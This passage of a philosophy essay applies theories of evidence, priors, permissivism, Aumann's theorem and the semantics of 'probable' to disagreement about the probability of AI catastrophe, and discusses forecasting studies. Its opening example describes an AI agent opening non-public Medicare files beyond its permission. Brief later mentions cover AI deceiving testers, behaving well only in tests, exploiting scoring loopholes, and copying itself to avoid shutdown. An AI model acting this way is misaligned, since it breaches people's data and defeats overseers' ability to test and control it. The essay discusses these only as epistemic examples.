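If people can't always tell what their evidence is, how can it guide them? Williamson replies that people can follow the rule "add salt when the water boils" even though they sometimes mistake something else for salt, as long as they are right often enough. He adds that other theories have the same difficulty, since it is often harder to tell what one is feeling than what is on the table. His reply works well for everyday beliefs, where people discover their mistakes and improve, but nobody has had that kind of practice with probabilities of AI catastrophe.

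### Insiders, outsiders and the Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. For several weeks, some people at the company knew something important about AI agents that the government did not.

Suppose an investigator at OpenAI and an official in Canberra know the same things apart from this incident, and that their shared knowledge makes it 20% probable that advanced AI is hard to keep within the limits its developers set. Suppose also that an incident like this is four times as probable if that is true as if it is false. In July the probability is 20% for both people, although the agent has already opened the files, because neither of them knows about it. In August the investigator learns of the incident, and the investigator's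 odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The official's probability remains 20%, and both figures are correct. On 10 September she learns what happened, and hers also becomes 50%.

Williamson allows the knowledge to belong to a person or to a community. In August, an OpenAI employee whom nobody had told was an outsider, like the official. A statement that "OpenAI's evidence" supports some p(doom) could therefore refer to what every employee knows or to everything the employees know collectively.

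The official's figure was correct but a poor guide to the risk, and averaging it with the investigator's would not have been a good substitute for hearing about the incident. Pooled evidence can support a conclusion that neither part supports. In an example of Williamson's, someone picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. One person learns that it is either 50 or an odd number below 50, and another learns that it is either 50 or an odd number above 50. For each of them, the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. If they tell each other what they know, they can work out that it is 50, and the probability that it is odd falls to 0. Likewise, two researchers who each give a low p(doom) could have evidence that is alarming when combined.

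Suppose that in August the official was certain that no AI agent had opened the files. On Williamson's theory, her evidence did not include this false belief. It included only what she knew, perhaps that her security staff had reported nothing unusual. On that evidence an intrusion may have been improbable, but it was still possible. The same applies to someone who is certain that AI can never pursue goals of its own, or that it is bound to kill everyone. If the belief is false, or true only by a lucky guess, it does not count towards their evidential probability of catastrophe, though it may well determine the p(doom) they state in public.

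It would be harsh to call the official unreasonable if her staff were usually reliable. The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised a similar objection to Williamson, about someone who seems to see blood on a knife because a demon is deceiving her. Her belief is surely better than one she adopted on a whim, but she may know nothing that supports it. Williamson answers that her belief comes from good habits of belief, which normally produce knowledge, and that having such habits is a different merit from having evidence.

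He also applies the distinction in the other direction. An employer who carefully reads only the CVs of candidates of one race and gender may believe only what he knows, including that his evidence favours one of those candidates. He is still at fault for how he collected that evidence. Similarly, a company that examined only the logs of the agents it already trusted could be correct that the evidential probability of disaster is low, and still be negligent.

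### How plausible is hard alignment before investigation?

AI is hard to align if it is hard to give it the goals its developers intend. To find the initial prior for the claim that advanced AI is hard to align, one has to consider only the claim's content and set aside everything people have learned about computers, companies, evolution and human nature.

The axioms settle a few comparisons. For example, "advanced AI is hard to align because it will deceive its testers" cannot be more plausible than "advanced AI is hard to align". But the axioms don't determine how plausible either claim is.

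The argument that alignment is probably hard because most possible goals are not the ones developers want depends on how one divides up the possible goals, which is the same problem as in the cube factory. Developers also don't choose goals at random, and people can learn only by investigation how well training steers a system towards particular goals. One reason to think alignment may be easier is that the hypothesis that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use may be more plausible in itself than the hypothesis that it behaves well only in tests, which resembles Goodman's grue. Williamson's prior can treat these hypotheses differently although they have the same form, but his theory does not include a method for measuring the difference.

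People who agree about the strength of the evidence can still reach very different probabilities if they start from different priors. To decide which prior is right, someone can only consult her sense of what is plausible and try to make it more consistent. Williamson allows that what counts as plausible in itself may vary with the context, so two people could both appeal to "the" initial prior and mean different probability functions.

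The philosopher James Joyce is sceptical about Williamson's theory, and the initial prior is perhaps the easiest part to doubt. Williamson argues in its defence that personalists are no better off. Almost any posterior follows from some coherent prior, so personalists have to assume that people start with reasonable priors when they explain why evidence supports a scientific theory. They judge which priors are reasonable by the same sense of plausibility. This is a fair reply to a personalist who claims to be more precise, but it does not help two researchers who disagree about whether to start at 10% or 50%.

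### Inductive knowledge and the coins

The philosopher Jeffrey Dunn argued in 2014 that the theory contradicts itself when people learn by induction. Suppose an investigator finds log entries E, and given everything she knew before, P(A | E) = 0.9, where A is the claim that the agent opened the files. When she learns E, the probability of A should rise to 0.9. But if she infers A from E and so comes to know it, A becomes part of her evidence and its probability is 1. Dunn objected that the entries had already raised the probability of A as far as they could, to 0.9, so the further rise is unexplained.

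Williamson, in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, replies that these are two events. First she learns E, and the probability becomes 0.9. Then, perhaps a few seconds later, she accepts A outright, and if circumstances are favourable she thereby knows it. He gives the example of the white smoke that rises from the Sistine Chapel when the cardinals have elected a pope. Someone who sees it can come to know that there is a new pope. If a disgruntled guard had lit the fire during the election, the observer would have had the same belief, but it would not have been knowledge.

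This answers the charge of contradiction, and it also makes the final step from 0.9 to 1 depend on circumstances that the investigator may be unable to check. Two investigators could see similar entries and reason in the same way, but A would have a probability of 1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, because something unusual had produced the second investigator's entries.

In *Probability and Scepticism*, Weatherson objects that counting everything we know about the future as evidence stretches the concept too far. Most people would say they know that AI will not wipe out humanity by next Tuesday. If they do, then on Williamson's theory that knowledge is part of their evidence, and the probability that it will is exactly 0. It also follows that anyone whose evidential probability of catastrophe is 5% does not know that there will be no catastrophe.

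Bacon, in *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*, draws stranger consequences from this kind of knowledge. Suppose someone knows that 1,000 fair coins on different planets will be flipped tomorrow, and that none can affect another. She surely knows that they won't all land heads, just as the owner of a ten-digit password normally knows that a hacker's single guess will fail. But if 1,000 heads has a probability of 0 and each coin has some probability of landing heads, the coins are not independent on her evidence, because multiplying their separate probabilities would give a number above 0. The result of a flip on Earth can then be evidence about coins near another star.

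Bacon shows that, given a few further assumptions about how she learns from seeing coins land, the sequences she cannot rule out are those that differ from the actual one in at most k places. With three coins and k = 1, there are four such sequences, the actual one and three that differ from it by one coin. Each coin lands as it actually will in three of the four. So the probability of heads is 3/4 for a coin that will land heads and 1/4 for a coin that will land tails, although she knows that both coins are fair.

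Bacon concludes that with 1,000 coins the probability of the actual result is almost 1 for each coin. This holds if k is small, but the probability falls to about 0.9 if k is 100 and to 0.513 if k is 499. Even k = 499 is low enough to rule out 1,000 heads when half the coins will land tails. Still, any departure from 1/2 is awkward. If AI failures were like these coins, a forecaster who knew that the chance of each failure was 1/2 would have a higher evidential probability for the failures that were going to happen, without any sign of which they were.

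Williamson could reject one of Bacon's assumptions, such as that seeing how one coin lands never gives new information about how the others could land, or he might accept the result. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) argues that people sometimes know truths that are objectively improbable, so he already expects knowledge and physical chance to diverge. But a forecaster who knows the chances, and has no other sign of what will happen, would still do better to use them.

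### Old evidence, and whether support is ideal credence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a difficulty for personalists, now called the problem of old evidence. On the usual account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h if e raises the probability of h. But once a person is certain of e, conditioning on it changes nothing. For example, AI researchers may have known for years that systems exploit loopholes in the rules for scoring them when someone thinks of a hypothesis that explains this. The old fact ought to support the new hypothesis, but it can no longer raise the researchers' credence in it. Williamson can compare P(h | e) with P(h) on the initial prior, which does not depend on when anyone learned e.

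Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, uses old evidence to argue that probabilities are not credences of any kind. A man called Clark draws a white ball from an urn of three balls and puts it back. Only afterwards does he learn that someone chose the urn by tossing a coin, from one with a single white ball and one with two. He calculates the probability that he has the first urn:

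(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3

This is clearly right, but the probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for drawing white were never Clark's credences. He had not thought of these two urns before he drew the ball, and afterwards he was certain it was white.

A personalist might say that these probabilities are the credences a person should have had at the beginning of his life. Climenhaga therefore imagines Ernest, who was pulled out of an urn as a baby, holding a white ball. This is the first thing Ernest learns, so he never has credences that don't already take it into account. Years later he hears how the urn was chosen, and the same calculation is still right.

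The philosopher Anna-Maria Eder has defended a link between evidential probability and ideal credences against Williamson's argument about the logical truth T. Climenhaga reports that one of her suggestions is to define the probability of h on e as the credence a person ought to have in h if e is her evidence. This would remove the need for a separate relation of support. The "ought" also partly avoids Williamson's example, since one can ask what credence an ordinary person ought to have without imagining a perfect being in her place.

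Climenhaga thinks old evidence defeats this proposal too. In his last case, God draws a ball from one of the two urns and creates conscious life only if it is white. If the ball comes from the first urn, the probability of conscious life is 1/3. But anyone who considers the question is conscious, so she could not rationally have a credence of 1/3 that there is conscious life. One could follow Eder in separating kinds of rationality, and imagine someone who reasons perfectly but has not reflected enough to notice that she is conscious. Climenhaga replies that a person may not be able to have the concept of consciousness without knowing that she is conscious. This reply is not decisive, because it depends on a disputed theory of concepts. His better argument is that we work out what the ideal reasoner would think by looking only at the balls and the rule for creating life, so it is unclear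 what the reasoner adds.

Some evidence about AI risk is of this kind, because every human forecaster knows that humanity has survived so far. Suppose that humanity had a 50% chance of surviving until now on one hypothesis about dangerous technology, and was certain to survive on another. Nobody could have had a credence of 50% that humans had survived, but on Climenhaga's view, survival still favours the second hypothesis by two to one. He leaves open whether a body of evidence supports each claim to just one degree, or to any of several degrees that people may choose among.

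## Whether people with the same evidence should agree

Matt and Abby are jurors in a murder trial. They consider the same evidence separately, and Matt becomes confident that the defendant is innocent, Abby that he is guilty. Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, asks what they learn about themselves when they compare conclusions. One of them is confident of something false, but it is less clear that either of them reasoned badly. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them has reasoned badly, because the evidence permits only one rational attitude to the defendant's guilt. A permissivist can say that Matt prefers simple hypotheses, that Abby prefers complicated ones that explain more, and that both are rational.

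On a weaker version of Uniqueness, a person's evidence and standards of reasoning together allow only one rational attitude, but standards can differ between people. Many permissivists accept this version. Suppose one AI researcher distrusts theoretical arguments with many steps and puts p(doom) at 2%, while a colleague who trusts such arguments puts it at 50%. On the weaker version, both figures could be rational on the same evidence, but the first researcher could not rationally switch to 50% unless her standards or evidence changed.

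### Pills, detectives and standards of reasoning

In 2005 the philosopher Roger White argued that permissivism makes careful reasoning pointless. Suppose Abby knows that the evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She can weigh the evidence, or she can take a pill that gives her one of these beliefs at random. Either way she ends up with a belief that the evidence permits, so it is hard to see why weighing the evidence would be a better way to find the truth. White also thought her belief would be arbitrary, because if she concluded that the defendant is guilty, she would have to admit that she could just as rationally have concluded that he is innocent.

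Richard Feldman argued in 2007 that people who have shared all their evidence cannot reasonably go on disagreeing. In his example, a detective has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and she knows that only one of them did it. She should suspend judgement, and so should a colleague who has all her evidence. If the two detectives still accuse different men, they might appeal to different starting points, but Feldman answered that once they have shared these too, each needs a reason to prefer her own. He was writing about belief, disbelief and suspended judgement, though, and his argument does not determine which probability two researchers should both adopt if one puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% and the other at 50%.

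White's pill is most troubling for someone who thinks that both beliefs are rational for the same person. Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that people have different standards of reasoning and that each person expects her own standards to lead her towards the truth, so she expects a random pill to do worse. The squared error used earlier to measure the accuracy of credences illustrates this. If a researcher whose p(doom) is 2% keeps that figure, she expects an error of 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02², or about 0.02. If a pill changes it to 50%, she expects an error of 0.25. A pill that is equally likely to change it to 50% or leave it at 2% therefore has an expected error of about 0.13, and she should refuse it. However, anyone with coherent credences expects her own to be the most accurate, including someone whose p(doom) is 99.9%, so the calculation is no evidence that a person's standards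 are good.

Thomas Kelly, also in 2014, drew on William James's point that people aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who cares more about avoiding errors will want stronger evidence before she believes anything. This is a good defence of permissivism about belief, but a weaker one of permissivism about probabilities. Two people could agree that the evidence makes catastrophe 90% probable while only one of them believes outright that it will happen.

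Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum imagined ten people in a room who have the same evidence but reason in different ways. On every question, nine of them reach the truth and one reaches the opposite conclusion, and nobody can predict who the exception will be. Each person's reasoning is right 90% of the time, far better than taking a pill that produces a belief at random, even though people sometimes reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Once someone learns that the other nine disagree with her, she has new evidence and should change her mind. The example also relies on a known record of success, which nobody has in judging AI catastrophes.

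Schultheis has a different argument against permissivism. Suppose the evidence permits any p(doom) from 5% to 15%. Nobody can judge the ends of this range exactly, so a researcher at 5% should think that the lower end might be 4%, 5% or 6%. She should therefore doubt that her own figure is rational, but she can be sure that 10% is. Schultheis argues that it is irrational to keep a credence that might be irrational when one knows of another that is certainly rational. So 5% is not rational, which contradicts the assumption that the evidence permits it.

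If 10% were the only rational figure, the researcher would doubt every exact figure, including 10%, so no alternative would be safer and the argument would not apply. Nor does it apply to pure personalism, which permits any coherent figure, so the permitted range has no edges to worry about. The argument is a problem for positions in between, which most permissivists hold.

Permissivists can answer that a researcher whose credence is 5% expects to become less accurate by moving to 10%. By her own probabilities, her expected squared error is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.05 at 10%. Schultheis holds that more rational credences are in general more accurate, which would be a reason to move anyway. But a permissivist who trusts her own standards need not accept that the generalization applies to her in this case.

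### Support and rational confidence

Keynes's 1921 theory implies uniqueness, because on that theory evidence supports a claim to a single degree, which is also the rational degree of confidence in the claim. Jaynes endorsed uniqueness for priors. Carnap's continuum weakens it, since people who choose different values of λ can reach different probabilities from the same observations. Personalists deny that everyone with the same evidence must have the same credence, but they come close to accepting uniqueness for each individual, because a person's prior and her evidence together leave her only one credence.

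Someone can believe in an objective relation of support and still be a permissivist, who thinks people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. For example, the billionth digit of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so for anyone who knows the axioms, the probability that the digit is 7 given their evidence is either 1 or 0. But a person who has not calculated the digit can reasonably be 10% confident that it is 7, even though her credence does not match the support.

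AI risk may be similar. Suppose the evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.08, but nobody can judge this precisely. Someone who estimates 5% and someone who estimates 12% are then both wrong, though neither has necessarily reasoned carelessly. A defender of uniqueness can reply that a fully rational person would have found the right figure. This makes uniqueness easier to defend but less useful for criticising actual people, since none of them is fully rational in that sense.

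### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, people cannot agree to disagree. If two people with the same prior condition on possibly different evidence, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

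Suppose Carla and Dev know that an AI system has a fault in exactly one of four components, each equally probable, and that the fault is dangerous if it is in component 1 or 4. The fault is actually in component 1. Carla learns from her test that it is in 1 or 2, so she gives danger a probability of 1/2. Dev learns from his test only that it is not in 4, so he gives danger 1/3. When Carla announces 1/2, Dev learns nothing, because she would have said the same if her test had shown that the fault was in 3 or 4. When Dev announces 1/3, Carla can infer that the fault is not in 4, but she already knew that, so she repeats 1/2. If her test had shown 3 or 4, she would now know that the fault was in 3 and would have said 0. Dev therefore concludes that it is in 1 or 2 and also moves to 1/2, so they agree without having told each other their test results.

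To prove this, let H be the claim and M the strongest proposition that is common knowledge between Carla and Dev. Carla's possible bodies of evidence divide M into parts. Her posterior for H must be the same number, a, in every part, since otherwise Dev could not be certain of it. P(H | M) is an average of her posteriors over these parts, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, P(H | M) equals Dev's posterior, b. They have the same prior, P, so a = b.

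Uniqueness would give fully rational people the common prior, while permissivism allows them to start from different ones. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, an article about groups in which any member can act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. It adds that whatever makes it hard for people to share data can also make it hard for their honest estimates to become common knowledge. In disputes about AI, it is doubtful both that people have identical priors and that their honest estimates are common knowledge. Researchers who have spent ten years thinking about little besides AI probably don't have the same prior as forecasters who study elections and wars. A company head may also have reasons to announce a higher or lower p(doom) than her real one, so listeners cannot be certain of her real figure.

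The theorem also requires common knowledge that both people are rational. If a sceptic thinks a vivid story has swayed a worried researcher too much, he won't treat her 25% as the result of conditioning on good evidence, so he has little reason to move his own estimate towards it. Public disagreement about AI therefore shows that at least one of Aumann's assumptions fails, but not which one.

### The persuasion tournament

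From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out whether discussion brings people closer to agreement. The participants were domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good estimates. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

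Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the difference came from a general outlook rather than from evidence about AI.

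Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One doubted that written comments, answered days later, could resolve such complicated questions. Another said replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the details. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Eighty hours of argument

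The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which is the source of the figures 0.25 and 0.001 that Lohn discusses. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk above 10%, starting from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

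For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which a sceptic and a concerned participant each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Everyone forecast the same event by 2100, either extinction or a collapse that left the world economy or population tiny for at least a million years.

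| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while five sceptics genuinely raised theirs and four lowered them. But three of the six concerned participants said they did so because of policy responses to AI in the months after GPT-4 came out, so arguments with sceptics may have had little effect on them. Another of the six had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, which is the kind of exchange of evidence the study was meant to encourage.

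Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well in a survey at the end, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Their forecasts on some other questions were also closer than their headline figures. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They gave chances of 30% and 40%, respectively, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two sides also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

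The Institute asked participants to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. They and the researchers produced about 250. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI systems would find one able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

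The sceptics' small change is not surprising. Someone who has a credence of 0.1% and trusts her way of updating must expect her later credence to average 0.1%. She can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or above, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%, and at most a 0.4% chance to reaching 25%. Small changes are also common among scientists who work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects about their experience. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

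### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

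The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

Before the event, people's estimates did not depend on how familiar they were with the subject. Afterwards, those less familiar with it gave higher estimates, so an hour of shared evidence had made the groups differ more. Keynes's idea of weight helps to explain this, because the newcomers had less evidence to begin with. But they may also have been responding to a persuasive speaker or to the mood of the room. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, so its results cannot distinguish good reasoning from persuasion.

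### The reasons people give

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied disagreement by using language models to extract guests' arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The models divided each argument into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions, and filled in premises that speakers left unstated. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

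There were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and judged the conclusions contradictory in 7,526 pairs, or 82%. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement in the pair. The table compares the kinds of premise in the arguments with the kinds of root disagreement.

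| Kind | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

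We can't conclude that optimists and pessimists have the same evidence and reason from it differently. A person's belief that training usually gives AI systems the intended goals is a causal premise, but she may hold it because of experiments her opponent has never seen. As Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons people give may also differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions.

### Standards, evidence or mistakes?

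The disagreements in these studies have at least three possible explanations. People may be reasoning by different standards that are all rational, as permissivists think. They may have different background evidence, or some of them may be making mistakes.

The sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments has three possible explanations. It could be a standard of reasoning as legitimate as its opposite. It could rest on evidence that is hard to share, because a superforecaster may have seen many clever arguments lead to bad predictions and be unable to list them all. Eighty hours is long for a study, but too short for participants to pass on everything they have learned in their careers. Or the distrust could be an error, if the sceptics are applying a rule that works for elections to a technology it does not suit. The same three explanations could apply to the concerned participants'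 trust in such arguments.

Mistakes may also be larger than people suppose. A commenter on the tournament announcement pointed out that when the Institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower, even though the wording of a question is not evidence about extinction. An employee of the Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less.

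A better study would start with a case that nobody has private knowledge about, such as a past technology with the names and dates removed. All participants would read the same file and take a test to check that they understood it. They would state a prior before reading the file and a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, given the pieces before it. If someone gave a prior of 10% and likelihood ratios that multiplied to 3, her posterior should be 25%. If she said 60%, or gave a very different answer when asked for odds or asked again a month later, she would have made a mistake, and the researchers could ask her to correct it.

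Participants would also list any outside facts they had used, and everyone would see the full list. A disagreement that then disappeared would have come from different evidence, while one that persisted among people with coherent and stable figures would probably come from different priors or standards. Researchers could use the same procedure for AI catastrophe, but it would be less reliable because people cannot write down everything they know about AI.

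Even this would not prove permissivism, since a defender of uniqueness could say that one of the remaining standards is wrong. To test that, researchers would need to see which standards lead to accurate probabilities across many cases with known outcomes. If two standards did equally well, it would be hard to call either irrational. If one did much worse, people would have some reason to distrust it about AI too.

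The tournament has begun to provide a record of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers when it was written. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. But across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The questions that come due in 2030 will show who better predicted AI progress, but a person can predict progress well and still misjudge how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

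## What speakers disagree about when they say catastrophe is probable

Ines works at an AI company, and Omar studies AI at a university. She says that AI catastrophe is probable, and he answers, "No, it isn't." He seems to contradict her, so apparently they can't both be right. If she had said "My p(doom) is 60%" and he had said "Mine is 5%", both could have been telling the truth, because each would have been reporting their own degree of belief. It would also have been odd for him to begin with "No". In *Modal disagreements*, Khoo gives a similar example, in which one person says "I think it's likely to rain" and another replies "No, I think it's not likely to rain."

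When Ines says "My p(doom) is 60%," she reports her credence, and it would be odd for Omar to answer "No." If "AI catastrophe is probable" also only reported her credence, "No" would be just as odd a reply to it. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, point out that when someone says rain is likely, people who trust her can believe what she said. Likewise, if Omar trusted Ines, he would come to believe that catastrophe is probable, and that belief is not about Ines. They add that assertion has no degrees. Someone who calls rain very likely asserts this no more strongly than someone who calls it unlikely, so the degree must be part of what she asserts.

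Philosophers of language disagree about what a sentence like "Catastrophe is probable" means. They have mostly discussed "might", as in "The keys might be in the drawer", but their accounts extend to "probably".

### "On my evidence" or "on our evidence"

According to contextualists, what "probable" means depends on a body of evidence, and the situation in which someone uses the word determines which one. "Nearby" is similar, since it depends on a place that the speaker need not mention. Suppose that "probable" means having a probability above 1/2, and let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. If each speaker means "on my evidence", they are saying:

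Ines: P(H | Ines's evidence) > 1/2

Omar: P(H | Omar's evidence) ≤ 1/2

Ines and Omar do not contradict each other, because both statements can be true, as the detective's figures on different days can. If they mean "on our joint evidence", they do contradict each other, because Ines says that P(H | Ines's evidence and Omar's evidence) is above 1/2 and Omar denies it. But neither knows the other's evidence, so neither can tell what the joint evidence supports.

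This is a problem even if Ines has thought about what Omar might know. Suppose she is 60% confident of catastrophe and thinks that adding his evidence to hers is equally likely to raise the probability to 90% or lower it to 30%. Her 60% is the average of the two. She can reasonably call catastrophe probable, but by her own estimate there is only a 50% chance that it is probable on their joint evidence.

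Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell describe the same difficulty with "might" in *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*. Bill is looking for a Picasso in a museum and asks two other visitors, "Have you checked hall A? The Picasso might be there." His question shows that he doesn't know what they know, so he can't be describing their joint knowledge. But if one of them has searched hall A, she can properly answer that it can't be there. If Bill were only describing his own knowledge, she would have no reason to contradict him.

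### How contextualists reply

Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies suggest that a sentence like "catastrophe is probable" raises several claims at once. Ines's own evidence can entitle her to say the sentence, while Omar denies that catastrophe is probable on their joint evidence. This explains why both of them speak sensibly, but it means that Omar is denying something Ines had no good reason to believe.

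Another reply is that "probable" means probable on the best available evidence. Khoo notes that "available" is flexible and can mean evidence that people could easily get or evidence that they can already use. If Ines has seen confidential test results, Omar could get them from her only if she is allowed to share them. Whether he has contradicted her would then depend on whether those results count as available, which most people who argue about AI have never settled.

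Contextualists can also deny that Omar's "No" means that Ines has said something false. In one of Khoo's examples, someone says on a Saturday that the bank is open, and a friend answers, "No, the bank might be open today", because it may be a national holiday. The friend is refusing to take it for granted that the bank is open, not claiming that it is closed. Khoo treats an assertion as a proposal about what the people in a conversation should take for granted, and "No" as a way to reject it. Omar might accept that Ines's evidence makes catastrophe probable and still refuse to plan as if it were probable. The linguist Craige Roberts likewise argues that a direct reply is about the speaker's evidence only when that evidence is at issue. When people are discussing what will happen, "No, it isn't" is more likely to be about that.

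Seth Yalcin's *Epistemic Modals* (2007) raised a different problem for contextualism. Sentences like "It is raining and it might not be raining" are hard to make sense of even as suppositions. Similarly, it is easy to suppose that AI will cause a catastrophe although our evidence makes one improbable, but hard to suppose that AI will cause a catastrophe and probably won't. If "probably" only described our evidence, these would be the same supposition. One explanation is that when we suppose something, we add it to the evidence by which we judge what is probable. Perl's *Shifty Contextualism About Epistemics* (2017) offers a new contextualist theory meant to account for such cases.

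### Relativism

In 2005 Andy Egan, John Hawthorne and Brian Weatherson proposed a relativist account of "might", which John MacFarlane later developed in detail. On this account, Ines and Omar are discussing a single claim, "AI catastrophe is probable", whose truth depends on the evidence of whoever assesses it. Ines can correctly call it true on her evidence while Omar correctly calls it false on his. They still contradict each other, because no body of evidence makes both her claim and his denial true, but each needs to know only their own evidence to assess the claim.

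If truth depends on the assessor's evidence, people must reassess old claims when they learn more. MacFarlane says a speaker should take back an earlier assertion if it is not true as assessed from her present position. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell apply this rule to Anthony Fauci, who said in March 2020 that hydroxychloroquine might be effective against Covid-19. By July he had concluded from randomised trials that it wasn't. A relativist would say that his claim was true as assessed in March but false as assessed in July, so he should take it back, although he did nothing wrong in making it. A contextualist would say that it was a true claim about the evidence in March, so he need not take it back.

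Similarly, on the relativist account, if AI never causes a catastrophe, historians who know this must call Ines's claim false, however strong her evidence was, though they can still call it reasonable. But the sentence "The evidence of 2026 made catastrophe probable" specifies the evidence, so its truth does not depend on what the historians know.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell also describe Cantwell's objectivism, in which a "might" claim is true only if someone who knew all the facts would accept it. This is hard to extend to "probably", because someone who knew all the facts would know whether AI will cause a catastrophe. "Catastrophe is probable" would then be true only if AI will cause one, and a forecaster who says 60% does not mean that.

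### Expressivism

Expressivists hold that Ines's sentence expresses her state of mind rather than describing anyone's evidence. In Yalcin's version, as Khoo explains it, a speaker who reports a state of mind wants others to believe that she has it, while one who expresses it wants them to share it. Omar can therefore accept Ines's report that her p(doom) is 60% and still answer "No" when she says that catastrophe is probable, because he declines to share her confidence.

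Expressivists need to explain how such sentences can contradict each other if they don't describe facts. Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, treats their contents as sets of probability measures, where standard theories use sets of possible worlds. A probability measure is a complete assignment of probabilities. The content of "AI catastrophe is probable" is then the set of measures m on which m(H) is above 1/2, and the content of Omar's denial is the set on which m(H) is 1/2 or less. No measure is in both sets, so nobody can coherently accept both sentences.

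This account explains the conflict clearly, but it does not settle who is right. Buchanan and Dogramaci object that if we ask Moss when the belief that rain is likely is true, she can only answer that it is true if rain is likely. A personalist may be content with that answer, but someone who wants to know whether Ines's evidence supports her claim needs a further theory.

### Probability claims as claims about support

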